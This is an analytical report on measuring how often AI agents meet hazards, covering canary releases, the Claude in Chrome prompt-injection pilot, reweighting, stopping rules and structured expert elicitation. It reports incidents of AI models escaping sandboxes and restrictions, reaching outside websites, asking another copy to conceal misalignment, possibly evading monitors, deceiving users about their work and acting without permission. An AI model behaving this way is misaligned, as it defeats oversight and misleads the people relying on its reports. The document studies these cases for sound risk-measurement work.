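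Outside access also came in steps. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of alpha testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, followed by defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the general version went first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users and API developers "in the coming days". This order helps to limit misuse, but it gives a poor sample of ordinary use because organisations in a security programme probably set different tasks from most subscribers. A gap of a few days also leaves little time to learn from the early users.

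Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, more tightly, offering it only to approved organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. Anthropic's system card for the model attributes all the severe incidents in internal use to earlier versions, which had not yet had their final safety training. One of those versions escaped from a secured test computer and leaked information. A failure rate based on these incidents would describe the earlier versions rather than the one offered to outsiders. A count of the situations that led to the incidents would remain more useful, because staff may keep giving the agent similar work after training changes how it responds.

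### Canary releases and rare harms

Software engineers have long used a form of gradual rollout called a *canary release*. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's guidance on running online services, defines this as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and an evaluation of that change. A small share of traffic goes to the new version, and the rest stays on the old one as a control. If the error rates differ too much, the engineers pause the rollout and send all traffic back to the old version.

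In Google's worked example, the new version fails 20% of requests. If 5% of traffic goes to it, only 1% of all requests fail. The engineers will also notice quickly, because 14 requests to the new version are enough for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

Serious harm by an agent is much rarer. The hypothetical agent makes 1.5 wrong deletions per 100,000 tasks and handles ten million tasks a day. A canary that gives its successor 5% of those tasks for four hours covers about 83,000 tasks. The developer would expect 1.25 wrong deletions if the rate were unchanged and 2.5 if it had doubled. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the developer would have to wait for a fourth wrong deletion before raising the alarm, and an agent with the doubled rate would make that many in only about a quarter of such canaries. Detecting the doubling 80% of the time would take about 600,000 tasks,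 or 29 hours of a 5% canary at this volume. A company that handles 10,000 tasks a day would need more than three years with the same 5% share.

Even these figures assume that somebody notices each deletion at once, when the owner of a file may not look for it until the following week. A four-hour canary also ends before any eight-hour job can finish, so the developer would be judging the agent on its shorter tasks. Going back to the old version repairs a faulty web service, but it doesn't restore deleted data or recall an email.

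Google's advice about comparing versions also applies well to agents. It warns against replacing the old version entirely and then comparing the periods before and after, because something else may have changed in between. With agents, the tasks could easily have changed. Google also warns that a bad canary can affect the control. If old and new agents work on the same company's shared files, the old agent may run into a mess the new one left, which would raise both rates and hide part of the difference.

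If a developer assigns customers to the canary at random, they should bring similar tasks to those of the remaining customers, apart from chance differences. A rollout that starts with one programme and moves on to paying subscribers doesn't have this advantage.

### The Claude for Chrome pilot

Anthropic's preview of a browser agent is one of the better-documented pilots. In August 2025, *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced that 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan would try an extension that let Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger was *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to make the agent do something its user never asked for.

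Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in a mode where Claude acts without asking for approval. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

These failure rates don't show how often real users would come across an attack. Anthropic gave this as a reason for the pilot, since internal tests could not reproduce which sites people visit, what they ask for and how malicious content appears. The number of successful attacks depends heavily on how often users meet them. If each of the 1,000 users had met one attack a month, and the attacks had been as effective as those in the first test, about 112 a month would have succeeded. If only one user in a hundred had met one each month, about one a month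 would have succeeded.

Some of Anthropic's precautions, though sensible, limited what it could learn. It looked for trusted testers whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive, blocked financial sites, and advised people not to use the agent on legal or medical ones. Because the agent could not open a bank's website, for example, Anthropic could not observe how often it would meet hazards there.

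Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans in December. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company now trains its models against a growing library of attacks, some found by monitoring real use. It retired the test it had developed for the pilot after none of the test's attacks succeeded against three newer models. On a harder test, without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% for Opus 5.

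The announcement gives no rate at which users encountered attacks, so it documents the pilot's effect on Anthropic's defences better than it answers the frequency question. It does show, though, that an agent's own choices affect how many attacks it encounters, even when testers plant them. The two percentages cover only attacks that the model saw, and fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 because of how it behaved.

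### How early users differ from later ones

An engineer at an AI company knows the agent's weak points and, when asking it to delete a machine, will probably give the machine's exact name, which makes hazardous situations rarer. But the same engineer may also give the agent harder work and access to valuable systems, which makes such situations more common. Job titles alone aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

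Early users also test limits on purpose. Attacks by OpenAI's own staff, for example, set off many of the monitor alerts described earlier. Such attacks help improve defences, but they inflate estimates of how often hazardous situations arise in ordinary use unless the testers label their sessions.

Internal use and customer use also differ in their safeguards. ITPro notes that OpenAI's rogue-agent incidents in 2026 came largely from internal evaluations rather than customer use. OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. A developer who included such incidents in a forecast for customers would therefore overstate the risk of harm, although customers' agents might still meet the same situations.

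Safeguards can also vary among customers who use the same model. When the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, Astra may ask the user to review the action before it continues, whereas in the API the task stops. An agent that continues can meet further hazards, so identical requests could lead to hazardous situations at different rates in ChatGPT or Codex than in the API.

Supervision may change after the pilot ends, too. In the Chrome pilot, Claude asked users before high-risk actions such as making a purchase, unless they had opted into an experimental autonomous mode. In the general version, Claude by default approves actions it judges safe, and a classifier checks them first. Users who have to approve fewer actions may watch less closely and delegate longer tasks. A pilot lasting a few weeks, while users are still curious about the tool, would show little of this behavior.

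### Reweighting by type of user

A developer can correct for an unrepresentative mix of users if it knows what the later mix will be. Suppose the company with the server agent for small shops runs a pilot of 20,000 tasks, mostly from experienced administrators, and counts how often a user asks the agent to delete a machine it can't find.

| User type | Pilot tasks | Situations | Frequency | Share of pilot | Expected share after launch | Weight |
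|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | 18,000 | 18 | 0.1% | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Shop owners | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% | 10% | 40% | 4 |

The raw frequency is 58 in 20,000, or 0.29%. To correct it, the company multiplies each type's frequency by its expected share after launch:

0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 2.0% = 0.86%

The corrected estimate is about three times the raw one. Weighting each task by its expected share divided by its pilot share (the last column) gives the same estimate.

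Reweighting reduces precision because each shop owner's task now counts four times. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 10,000, so for a hazard that is equally common in both groups, the pilot is about as precise as an unweighted sample half its size. If chance is the only source of error, the 95% interval for the corrected frequency is about 0.61% to 1.11%.

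The true uncertainty is probably larger. Suppose the 2,000 shop-owner tasks came from 20 people who each set 100, and one person with badly labelled servers accounted for 25 of the 40 situations. Without that person, the shop owners' frequency would be 0.79% and the overall estimate 0.38%. The company should therefore count the users who met the hazard as well as the tasks that contained it.

The correction also assumes that the shop owners in the pilot resemble those who will come later. People who volunteer to test a server agent may keep tidier records than people who start using it because it came with their hosting plan. If the later shop owners meet the situation in 4% of tasks, the overall frequency will be 1.66%, and weighting by user type will not reveal this. The company could split the types further, for instance by whether the user keeps backups or gives the agent full access,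 but each group would then contain fewer tasks.

Reweighting fails completely for a type of user who is missing from the pilot. Suppose resellers, who each manage hundreds of shops through one account, will bring 10% of tasks after launch, and the other two types keep their proportions. If r is the resellers' frequency, the total is

0.9 × 0.86% + 0.1 × r

The estimated rate is 0.78% if resellers are as careful as administrators, and 1.77% if they meet the situation in 10% of their tasks. The pilot included no resellers, so it gives no reason to prefer either figure. Their weight would be their 10% share of tasks after launch divided by their zero share in the pilot, so even a much larger pilot would not help unless it included some of them.

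### What a small sample can and cannot count

A pilot measures common hazards well. The 58 situations in the example are enough for a usable estimate, and the developer can read each one to see what the user meant and whether the agent should have asked. The chance of seeing a hazard falls quickly as hazards get rarer. In 20,000 independent tasks, the developer has a 98% chance of seeing at least one instance of a hazard that occurs once in 5,000 tasks, 63% for one in 20,000, 18% for one in 100,000 and 2% for one in a million.

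If a hazard never appears in a pilot of 20,000 tasks, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5 occurrences per 10,000 tasks. This bound applies only to people like those in the pilot, working under the same safeguards.

Pilots can also reveal kinds of behaviour that nobody thought to test. During internal testing, OpenAI noticed its agents communicating with other agents working for the same user in the same Codex software. The Astra card's tests of communication between agents do not measure this.

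Finding a few surprises may mean that many more remain. Suppose an agent has 100 kinds of rare failure, each occurring once in a million tasks. A pilot of 20,000 tasks would turn up about two of them, and fixing both would leave 98% of the danger. Developers can use the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, to gauge what a pilot has missed. It estimates the chance that the next task will reveal an unseen kind as roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tasks. Here that is two in 20,000, or one in 10,000, which is the combined rate of all 100 failures. The estimate is very noisy with so few cases, but it shows why a few different failures seen once each should worry a developer more than the same number of repeats of one failure.

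A low count of incidents from internal use can mean that the monitor is missing cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol and was reassured that OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use had caught misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Developers therefore need to check the monitor before treating a lower count as an improvement.

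Records from staff use can provide material for that check. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, in September 2026. Before the launch, it took recordings of dots used by its employees and had Astra edit them so that one action was no longer allowed, for example by removing the user's permission. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories and measured how many a reviewing model rejected. It also ran the reviewer on 5,000 unedited staff requests to see how often it would block ordinary work. The edited cases measure how well the reviewer detects violations in realistic settings, but not how often violations occur.

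### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal testing can also prevent a launch. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and was sometimes dishonest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

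Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. The model had improved on laziness.

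The published reasons concern failures in tests, and neither news report gives a rate per task or a count from ordinary staff work. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI was willing to act on evidence from before launch, but not how accurately that evidence would have predicted harm to customers. Making the agent less lazy may also have changed how often it met hazardous situations. If an agent gives up when it is denied access to a server, it never reaches the folder where somebody left a password, which a more persistent successor probably reaches more often, even on the same tasks.

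Withholding a model also prevents developers from comparing their forecast with customers' experience. If they release only the agents that do well before launch, they never learn whether their warnings about the others were right. Continued internal use could provide a partial check, but ITPro reports that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model.

OpenAI's standard evidently allowed some regression in how a model describes its work. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, the next release in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, tended to omit known obstacles, which resembles one of the complaints about GPT-6.1.

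### When to stop a pilot

A developer should decide before a pilot begins what would pause it, because people are tempted to explain away an incident once a launch date is close. The simplest rule is to pause after the first severe harm. This protects later participants, but a pilot that never triggers the rule is only weak evidence that severe harm is rare. If severe harm occurs on average once in 100,000 tasks, 82% of 20,000-task pilots will finish without any.

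Counting hazardous situations can give an earlier warning than waiting for harm. Suppose the launch plan assumes that users refer to a missing item once in 2,000 tasks. A pilot of 20,000 tasks should then contain about ten such cases, with less than a 1% chance of 20 or more. A developer who counted 20 could pause and narrow the agent's permissions before anyone lost a file.

Repeated checks need a stricter threshold. If a developer tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Stopping after a set number of failures can also bias the estimated failure rate. Suppose the pilot ends at the fifth wrong deletion, which happens on task 250,000. An estimate of 5/250,000 is too high on average because the pilot always ends on a failure. Using 4/249,999 corrects for this.

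Someone must also be able to act on a rule quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model that was supposed to be training offline got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the company didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 900 actions in two and a half hours. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra automatically stops potentially unauthorised activity, though this sometimes interrupts legitimate work.

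### Learning from people who did not volunteer

Participants can agree to the risks of a pilot, but their agents also handle other people's messages, shared files and websites. According to Mint, the Australian government and the United Nations were among the organisations that found OpenAI's agents had gained access to their websites. Those agents were not part of a customer pilot, but the organisations affected also had no chance to refuse the risk.

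If a developer skips the pilot, more customers will meet the same hazards at launch, with fewer people watching. This is a strong argument for live exposure when the pilot is large enough to reveal the hazards. It is much weaker for a harm that occurs once in a million tasks, because a 20,000-task pilot would expose people to that harm with almost no chance of learning anything about it. Google expects engineers to be reasonably confident in a release before any canary begins, and this matters more for agents because some of their mistakes are permanent.

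Developers can often learn how common a hazard is without letting the harm happen. If the agent must get approval for every deletion, they can still use the log to count how often it couldn't find the named item and proposed deleting a different one. The approval step changes what happens next in the task, but only after the log has recorded the situation.

Protecting sensitive users during a pilot makes it harder to measure how often hazards arise. A hospital that stays out of the pilot avoids the agent's early mistakes, but if it joins at launch, the developer has no record of the situations its staff create. One compromise is to admit such users late in the pilot and give the agent read-only access, so that it proposes actions and a person carries them out. Where even that is too risky, the developer has to ask people who know the work how often hazardous situations are likely to arise.

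## Structured estimates from experts

A developer can ask its engineers how often a new agent will meet a hazard, but casual answers are unreliable. People interpret the question differently, defer to whoever speaks first and rarely say how unsure they are. Structured elicitation tries to limit these problems. Experts answer one precise question separately, give a range as well as a best guess, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. The organiser combines the final answers by a rule chosen in advance. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) points out that such judgments are always subjective, but that people should still make them as carefully and scientifically as they can.

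Take the question of how many tasks per 1,000 will tempt an unreleased coding agent to use a credential, such as a password or access token, that nobody gave it. One expert might count every task with a stray password in a file, and another only the tasks where the agent has a reason to use it. A more precise version would be:

> Of every 1,000 tasks customers give the agent in its first 30 days, in how many will the agent be able to read a credential it isn't authorized to use, find that every permitted way of finishing the task fails, and have nobody available to answer a question within ten minutes?

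This version counts situations whether or not the agent gives in, and a grader could check the answer against logs after launch.

One AI study lost some of its data because its questions were vague. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe a pilot by the nonprofit SaferAI in which cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with help from a language model of a given ability. During the workshop, the experts asked what defences to assume, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the reference problem once or every time. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

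### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. Experts read the same briefing and send in estimates with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons behind unusual answers, and the experts revise until their estimates settle. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, which is long for a company that replaces its agents every few months.

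The IDEA protocol is a shorter variant whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it. For each quantity, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss their answers and make a second, private estimate. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguity and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree.

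Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the organiser has to convert their ranges to the same level. Suppose an expert's best guess for the credential question is 6 per 1,000, and they are 60% confident that the true rate is between 2 and 20. A simple way to get an 80% range is to multiply the distance on each side of the best guess by 80/60, which gives about 0.7 to 25.

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the method on questions about natural resources. Pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussing and revising the estimates improved them further.

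The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) aims for consensus. According to Gosling's *SHELF* (2018), a facilitator guides the experts as they share information and settle on one answer. The experts normally record their own judgments first, then agree on a probability distribution that an impartial observer might reasonably hold after hearing the discussion. The facilitator therefore has a lot of influence, although SHELF's official site suggests that an untrained person who follows the documentation carefully should do the job competently.

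When experts don't reach consensus, the rule for combining their estimates can greatly change the result. If five experts estimate 2, 5, 8, 10 and 100 per 1,000, the mean is 25, the median is 8 and the geometric mean is about 10. A developer that chose among these after seeing them could pick the one that best supported launching on schedule.

Discussion can also create agreement that means little. SaferAI's pilot used the IDEA protocol with two separate groups and measured the language model's ability by the hardest hacking puzzle it could solve. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three experts in one group first gave estimates of 40% to 60%, and the two in the other gave 32% and 35%. After discussion, the first group's estimates were 55% to 60%, and both experts in the second group gave 33%. The estimates within each group moved closer together, but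 the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points.

The groups disagreed about whether the ability to solve puzzles is good evidence of the ability to do real malware work, which is messier. A developer that had run only one group would have seen close agreement and missed the main dispute. Running two groups on the credential question would guard against this at little extra expense.

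### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Alongside the real question, experts answer *seed questions* from their field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each seed question, they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bands. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall in the respective bands.

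The calibration score measures how far the expert's results depart from those shares. With N seed questions, the organiser calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in band i and pᵢ is the expected share. The score is approximately the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large, which a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom supplies.

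Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the first expert's four bands, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. They fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across the second expert's bands, so six of the ten lie outside a range that should contain 90% of them, and the score is about 0.002.

An information score then rewards narrow ranges. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the two scores combine into an overall score, which determines the expert's weight. Calibration usually affects the weight much more than information does. In the example, the overconfident expert would need an information score more than 400 times as high to receive equal weight.

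Analysts have used the classical model for volcanic eruptions, aviation safety and public health. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reviewed 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one. However, this comparison overstates the advantage of performance weighting because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on some questions and tested them on others, performance weighting did less well. It still has more support than most ways of choosing which experts to believe.

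Writing the seed questions is the harder problem for agent developers. The answers must be known rates, which public incident records don't contain. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), for example, gives each campaign one record however many systems it affected, and it doesn't count the tasks that went well. A developer could use its own logs to ask in how many of 1,000 tasks last month the old agent opened a file containing a password. But staff who have seen the dashboards would be answering from memory rather than estimating, and outsiders may know too little about the product to answer. Even an expert who does well on such questions has shown only that they understand the old agent and its users well.

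Developers who can't write at least ten or so good seed questions should probably weight their experts equally, because luck has a large effect on the calibration score when there are very few questions.

### Breaking the question into factors

Few people have a feel for how often an agent will face a tempting credential. They may find it easier to estimate the conditions that create the temptation:

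- the share of tasks in which an unauthorised credential is within reach
- among those tasks, the share in which every permitted route is blocked
- among the tasks that meet both conditions, the share in which no human is available

If the answers are 25%, 10% and 40%, the situation frequency is

0.25 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.01, or 10 tasks per 1,000

The words "among those tasks" are essential. If permitted routes are blocked in 4% of all tasks but in 10% of tasks with a credential in reach, an expert who gives the overall figure will lower the estimate from 10 to 4 per 1,000. The two conditions could easily occur together, because both are common in work on complicated servers.

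Blocked routes are a reasonable factor to include. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) audits 22 incidents, and the developers repeatedly mention impossible tasks or missing files in their explanations. But only one of the 22 occurred in deployment, so the audit supports including the factor but doesn't show how often customers' tasks are blocked.

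Errors in the factors multiply. If each of the three could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of eight, which gives a range of 1.25 to 80 per 1,000. Independent errors usually cancel to some extent. On a logarithmic scale, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the combined factor is 2^√3, or about 3.3, and the range shrinks to about 3 to 33 per 1,000. Shared errors don't cancel, so a panel that imagines customers to be tidier than they are might put every factor 1.5 times too low, making its final answer 3.4 times too low.

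The list of factors can also omit some of the ways the hazard can arise. An agent might use somebody else's token because it is quicker, even though there is a permitted way to do the task. A new agent may also gain access to more credentials by searching for them, as GPT-6 Astra did.

SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) discusses the trade-off in breaking an estimate into factors. Narrow factors are easier to estimate and show where experts disagree, but any explicit list of pathways will miss some that an expert's overall judgment might have covered. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for different factors, and the product of their estimates then doesn't describe a coherent scenario. A sensible check is to ask experts for the overall rate first, then the factors, and have them explain any large difference between the overall rate and the product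 of the factors.

Breaking up the question also shows the developer what to measure. The developer could scan a sample of the old agent's workspaces for readable credentials. If the scan determined the first factor, the independent-error range would narrow only from about 3–33 to about 4–27 per 1,000, because the other two factors would still be guesses.

### What AI-risk panels have estimated

SaferAI has gone furthest in applying factor-by-factor estimation to AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change these figures, and nine accepted. These experts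 worked only on the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each of them. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other eight kinds of attack.

The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, but it is a bad sign for anyone who wants experts to estimate a count of hazardous situations. The experts' ranges were also an unreliable guide to who was likely to be wrong. People far from the group's average should give wider ranges if they recognise that they may be mistaken, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged only 0.38 and ran from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. The researchers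 advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) applies methods from older safety-critical industries to AI. It offers a workbook in which assessors identify hazards, trace the paths from each hazard to harm and record the reasoning behind their estimates.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the largest panel, but covered much broader harms. In its three-round Delphi study, 272 experts assessed 24 risks. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5% if current practices continue, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, not how accurate that opinion is. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than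 calibrated frequencies.

This panel's estimates differ from those of professional forecasters partly because the two groups used different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. One of them, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi panel set it at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

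| Study | Panel | What the panel estimated | Scored against known results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's malware pilot | 7 experts, 5 on the harder puzzles | Chance that criminals create working malware | No |
| SaferAI's ransomware model | 9 experts | Attackers, attempts, success and damage | No |
| Delphi study of 24 risks | 272 experts | Probability and severity of harm | No |
| *Scalable Delphi* | 5 simulated experts per run | Agents' success rates on hacking tests | Yes |

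None of these panels estimated how often an agent would meet a hazardous situation in ordinary use. The closest quantity they estimated was attack attempts per year, but that depends on what attackers choose to do. The studies therefore show how to organise a panel on agent hazards but give almost no evidence of how accurate its answers would be.

### Language models as simulated experts

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the human panel with language models playing five different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They tested the panels on three hacking benchmarks by hiding one result at a time and asking the panel to estimate it from the rest. The average error for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' results gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points.

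This success was on a much easier kind of question, because the panels saw how similar agents had performed on the same benchmark. On one benchmark, they made their largest errors when the hidden agent was better than all the others, which is the position of a developer launching a more capable agent. The simulated experts were also overconfident about individual answers. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

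The opinions of five simulated experts are not independent. On SaferAI's ransomware questions, different personas on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the discussion round, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. The personas' final agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because they may share many errors, as the simulated users described earlier did. A developer would learn more by asking several different models and looking at the spread of their first answers.

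Murray, Quarks and colleagues compared their own simulated experts with the human panel. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its factors, the difference in the estimated increase in total risk could exceed a factor of ten. For example, if three factors were each 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37.

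Simulated experts may be most practical for testing the wording of a question. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of the ransomware study, the briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five personas on each model started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. The personas' written reasoning showed the confusion, and rewording the question removed it. A developer could test the credential question on simulated experts in an afternoon, before taking up weeks of human experts' time.

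### Asking how much the rate will change

Another reason for caution is that most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as Benjamin Todd found when he scored past forecasts in October 2026. Experts who expect too little of a new agent may underestimate how much access users will give it, and so how often it will have a credential within reach. But they may also underestimate its skill at finding permitted routes, and so overestimate how many of its tasks will be blocked. A developer therefore can't tell from this record alone whether to raise or lower an estimate of how often a situation will arise.

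A better approach may be to ask experts how the rate will change from the predecessor's. Suppose logs show that the old agent met the credential situation in 6 of every 1,000 tasks. The panel expects credentials to be in reach 1.5 times as often, because the new agent connects to more systems. It expects blocked routes to be 0.8 times as common, because the agent is better at finding permitted ones, and a human to be absent 1.5 times as often. The new rate is then

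6 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 10.8 per 1,000

If each ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1.3 and the errors are independent, the range is about 7 to 17 per 1,000, compared with 3 to 33 for the estimate built from absolute factors. The developer could use the narrower range as a prior and update it with counts from a pilot.

The improvement depends on experts being better at judging how a rate will change than at judging the rate itself. This is plausible because the logs already reflect how untidy customers' systems are and how often people leave an agent unattended, so experts no longer have to guess these things. If the monitor misses the same share of situations for both agents, the error cancels in the ratio but remains in the final rate. In its studies, SaferAI likewise gave experts a baseline without AI and asked how AI would change it, but didn't test whether they would have done worse without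 the baseline.

Experts may also find it easier to criticise a figure than to produce one. When SaferAI secretly falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, the cybersecurity expert reviewing the model objected to all three. The test involved only one person, but it suggests that experts won't necessarily accept a baseline they are shown.

Ratios are also easier to score. After each launch, the developer can measure how much the rate changed, provided that it used the same definition and detector before and after. Past changes can then serve as seed questions for the next panel, and they resemble the real question more closely than general questions about the old agent. The panel's estimates can also be compared with a simple baseline, the assumption that the ratio is 1. Replay struggled to beat that baseline in OpenAI's chat study, and a developer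 shouldn't assume that experts will do better.

Ratios work only when the predecessor has met the situation often enough to give a usable rate. If the old agent could not read credentials, its rate was zero, and multiplying that by any ratio still gives zero, even if the new agent can read them. The panel then has to estimate the new situation's frequency from its factors, which gives a wider range.

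## How the situations change when an agent gains tools and works longer

An agent that can read credentials for the first time has no old rate to start from, and credentials are only one example. Greater ability can change the situations an agent meets in four ways:

- Users give it harder tasks and supervise it less.
- New tools create situations that no old log contains.
- Longer runs give it more chances to meet a hazard.
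- Its own actions lead it to places its predecessor never reached, such as a settings file the old agent would not have opened.

Agents often gain tools and start working longer at the same time. An agent that can send email, for example, will also get tasks that last for days because it has to wait for replies.

### Why reweighting can't fill the gap

Reweighting can correct for a familiar kind of task becoming more common, but it can't account for a task that never appears in the old logs, just as it can't account for the resellers missing from the pilot example. Williams and colleagues accept that even oversampling risky conversations would not be enough for hazards that come from new abilities and that old conversations don't bring out.

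A situation can be missing from a log because it is rare or because the old agent could not get into it. Logging more tasks will eventually capture a rare situation, but not a wrong payment by an agent that had no way to pay. If 100,000 of the old agent's tasks contain no wrong payments, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 per 100,000, but that bound doesn't apply to a successor with a payment tool.

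The gap can be large even if the new work is a small share of the total. If 5% of the new agent's tasks involve payments and a fifth of those are hazardous, payments alone add one percentage point to the situation frequency.

### How exposure builds up over a long run

Suppose an agent has a 0.01% chance of meeting a hazardous situation at each step, where a step is one tool call. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one hazardous situation in n steps is

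1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

The chance of meeting at least one hazard is 0.2% in a run of 20 steps and about 18% in a run of 2,000. The risk per step is the same in both runs, but a user who delegates the longer job is about 90 times as likely to expose the agent to a hazard.

Real steps are not independent. The table shows four ways in which the hazard could behave, all of which look the same in short runs:

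| Chance of a hazardous situation at each step | Within 20 steps | Within 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% throughout | 0.2% | 18% |
| 1% in one run out of 100, zero in the others | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.01% at first, doubling every 500 steps | 0.2% | 66% |
| 0.01% for the first 20 steps, then zero | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Hazards might cluster in a few runs because a few customers have badly organised servers. They might become more common as a run goes on, because the agent gains more access as it works or because it has tried all the ordinary methods and starts on riskier ones. They might occur only at the start if the only danger lies in choosing what to work on.

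A developer who has only 20-step runs can't tell these cases apart. With longer runs, the developer can count the situations that arise at each step and divide by the number of runs still going at that step. Late steps may still look more dangerous only because the easy tasks have finished and the hard ones remain. Comparing early and late steps within the same long runs avoids this problem.

### Changes that follow users and changes that follow models

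Anthropic has measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest runs grew smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that better models were not the only cause. Other possible causes it lists are growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

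The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks. Exposure can therefore rise or fall while the model stays the same.

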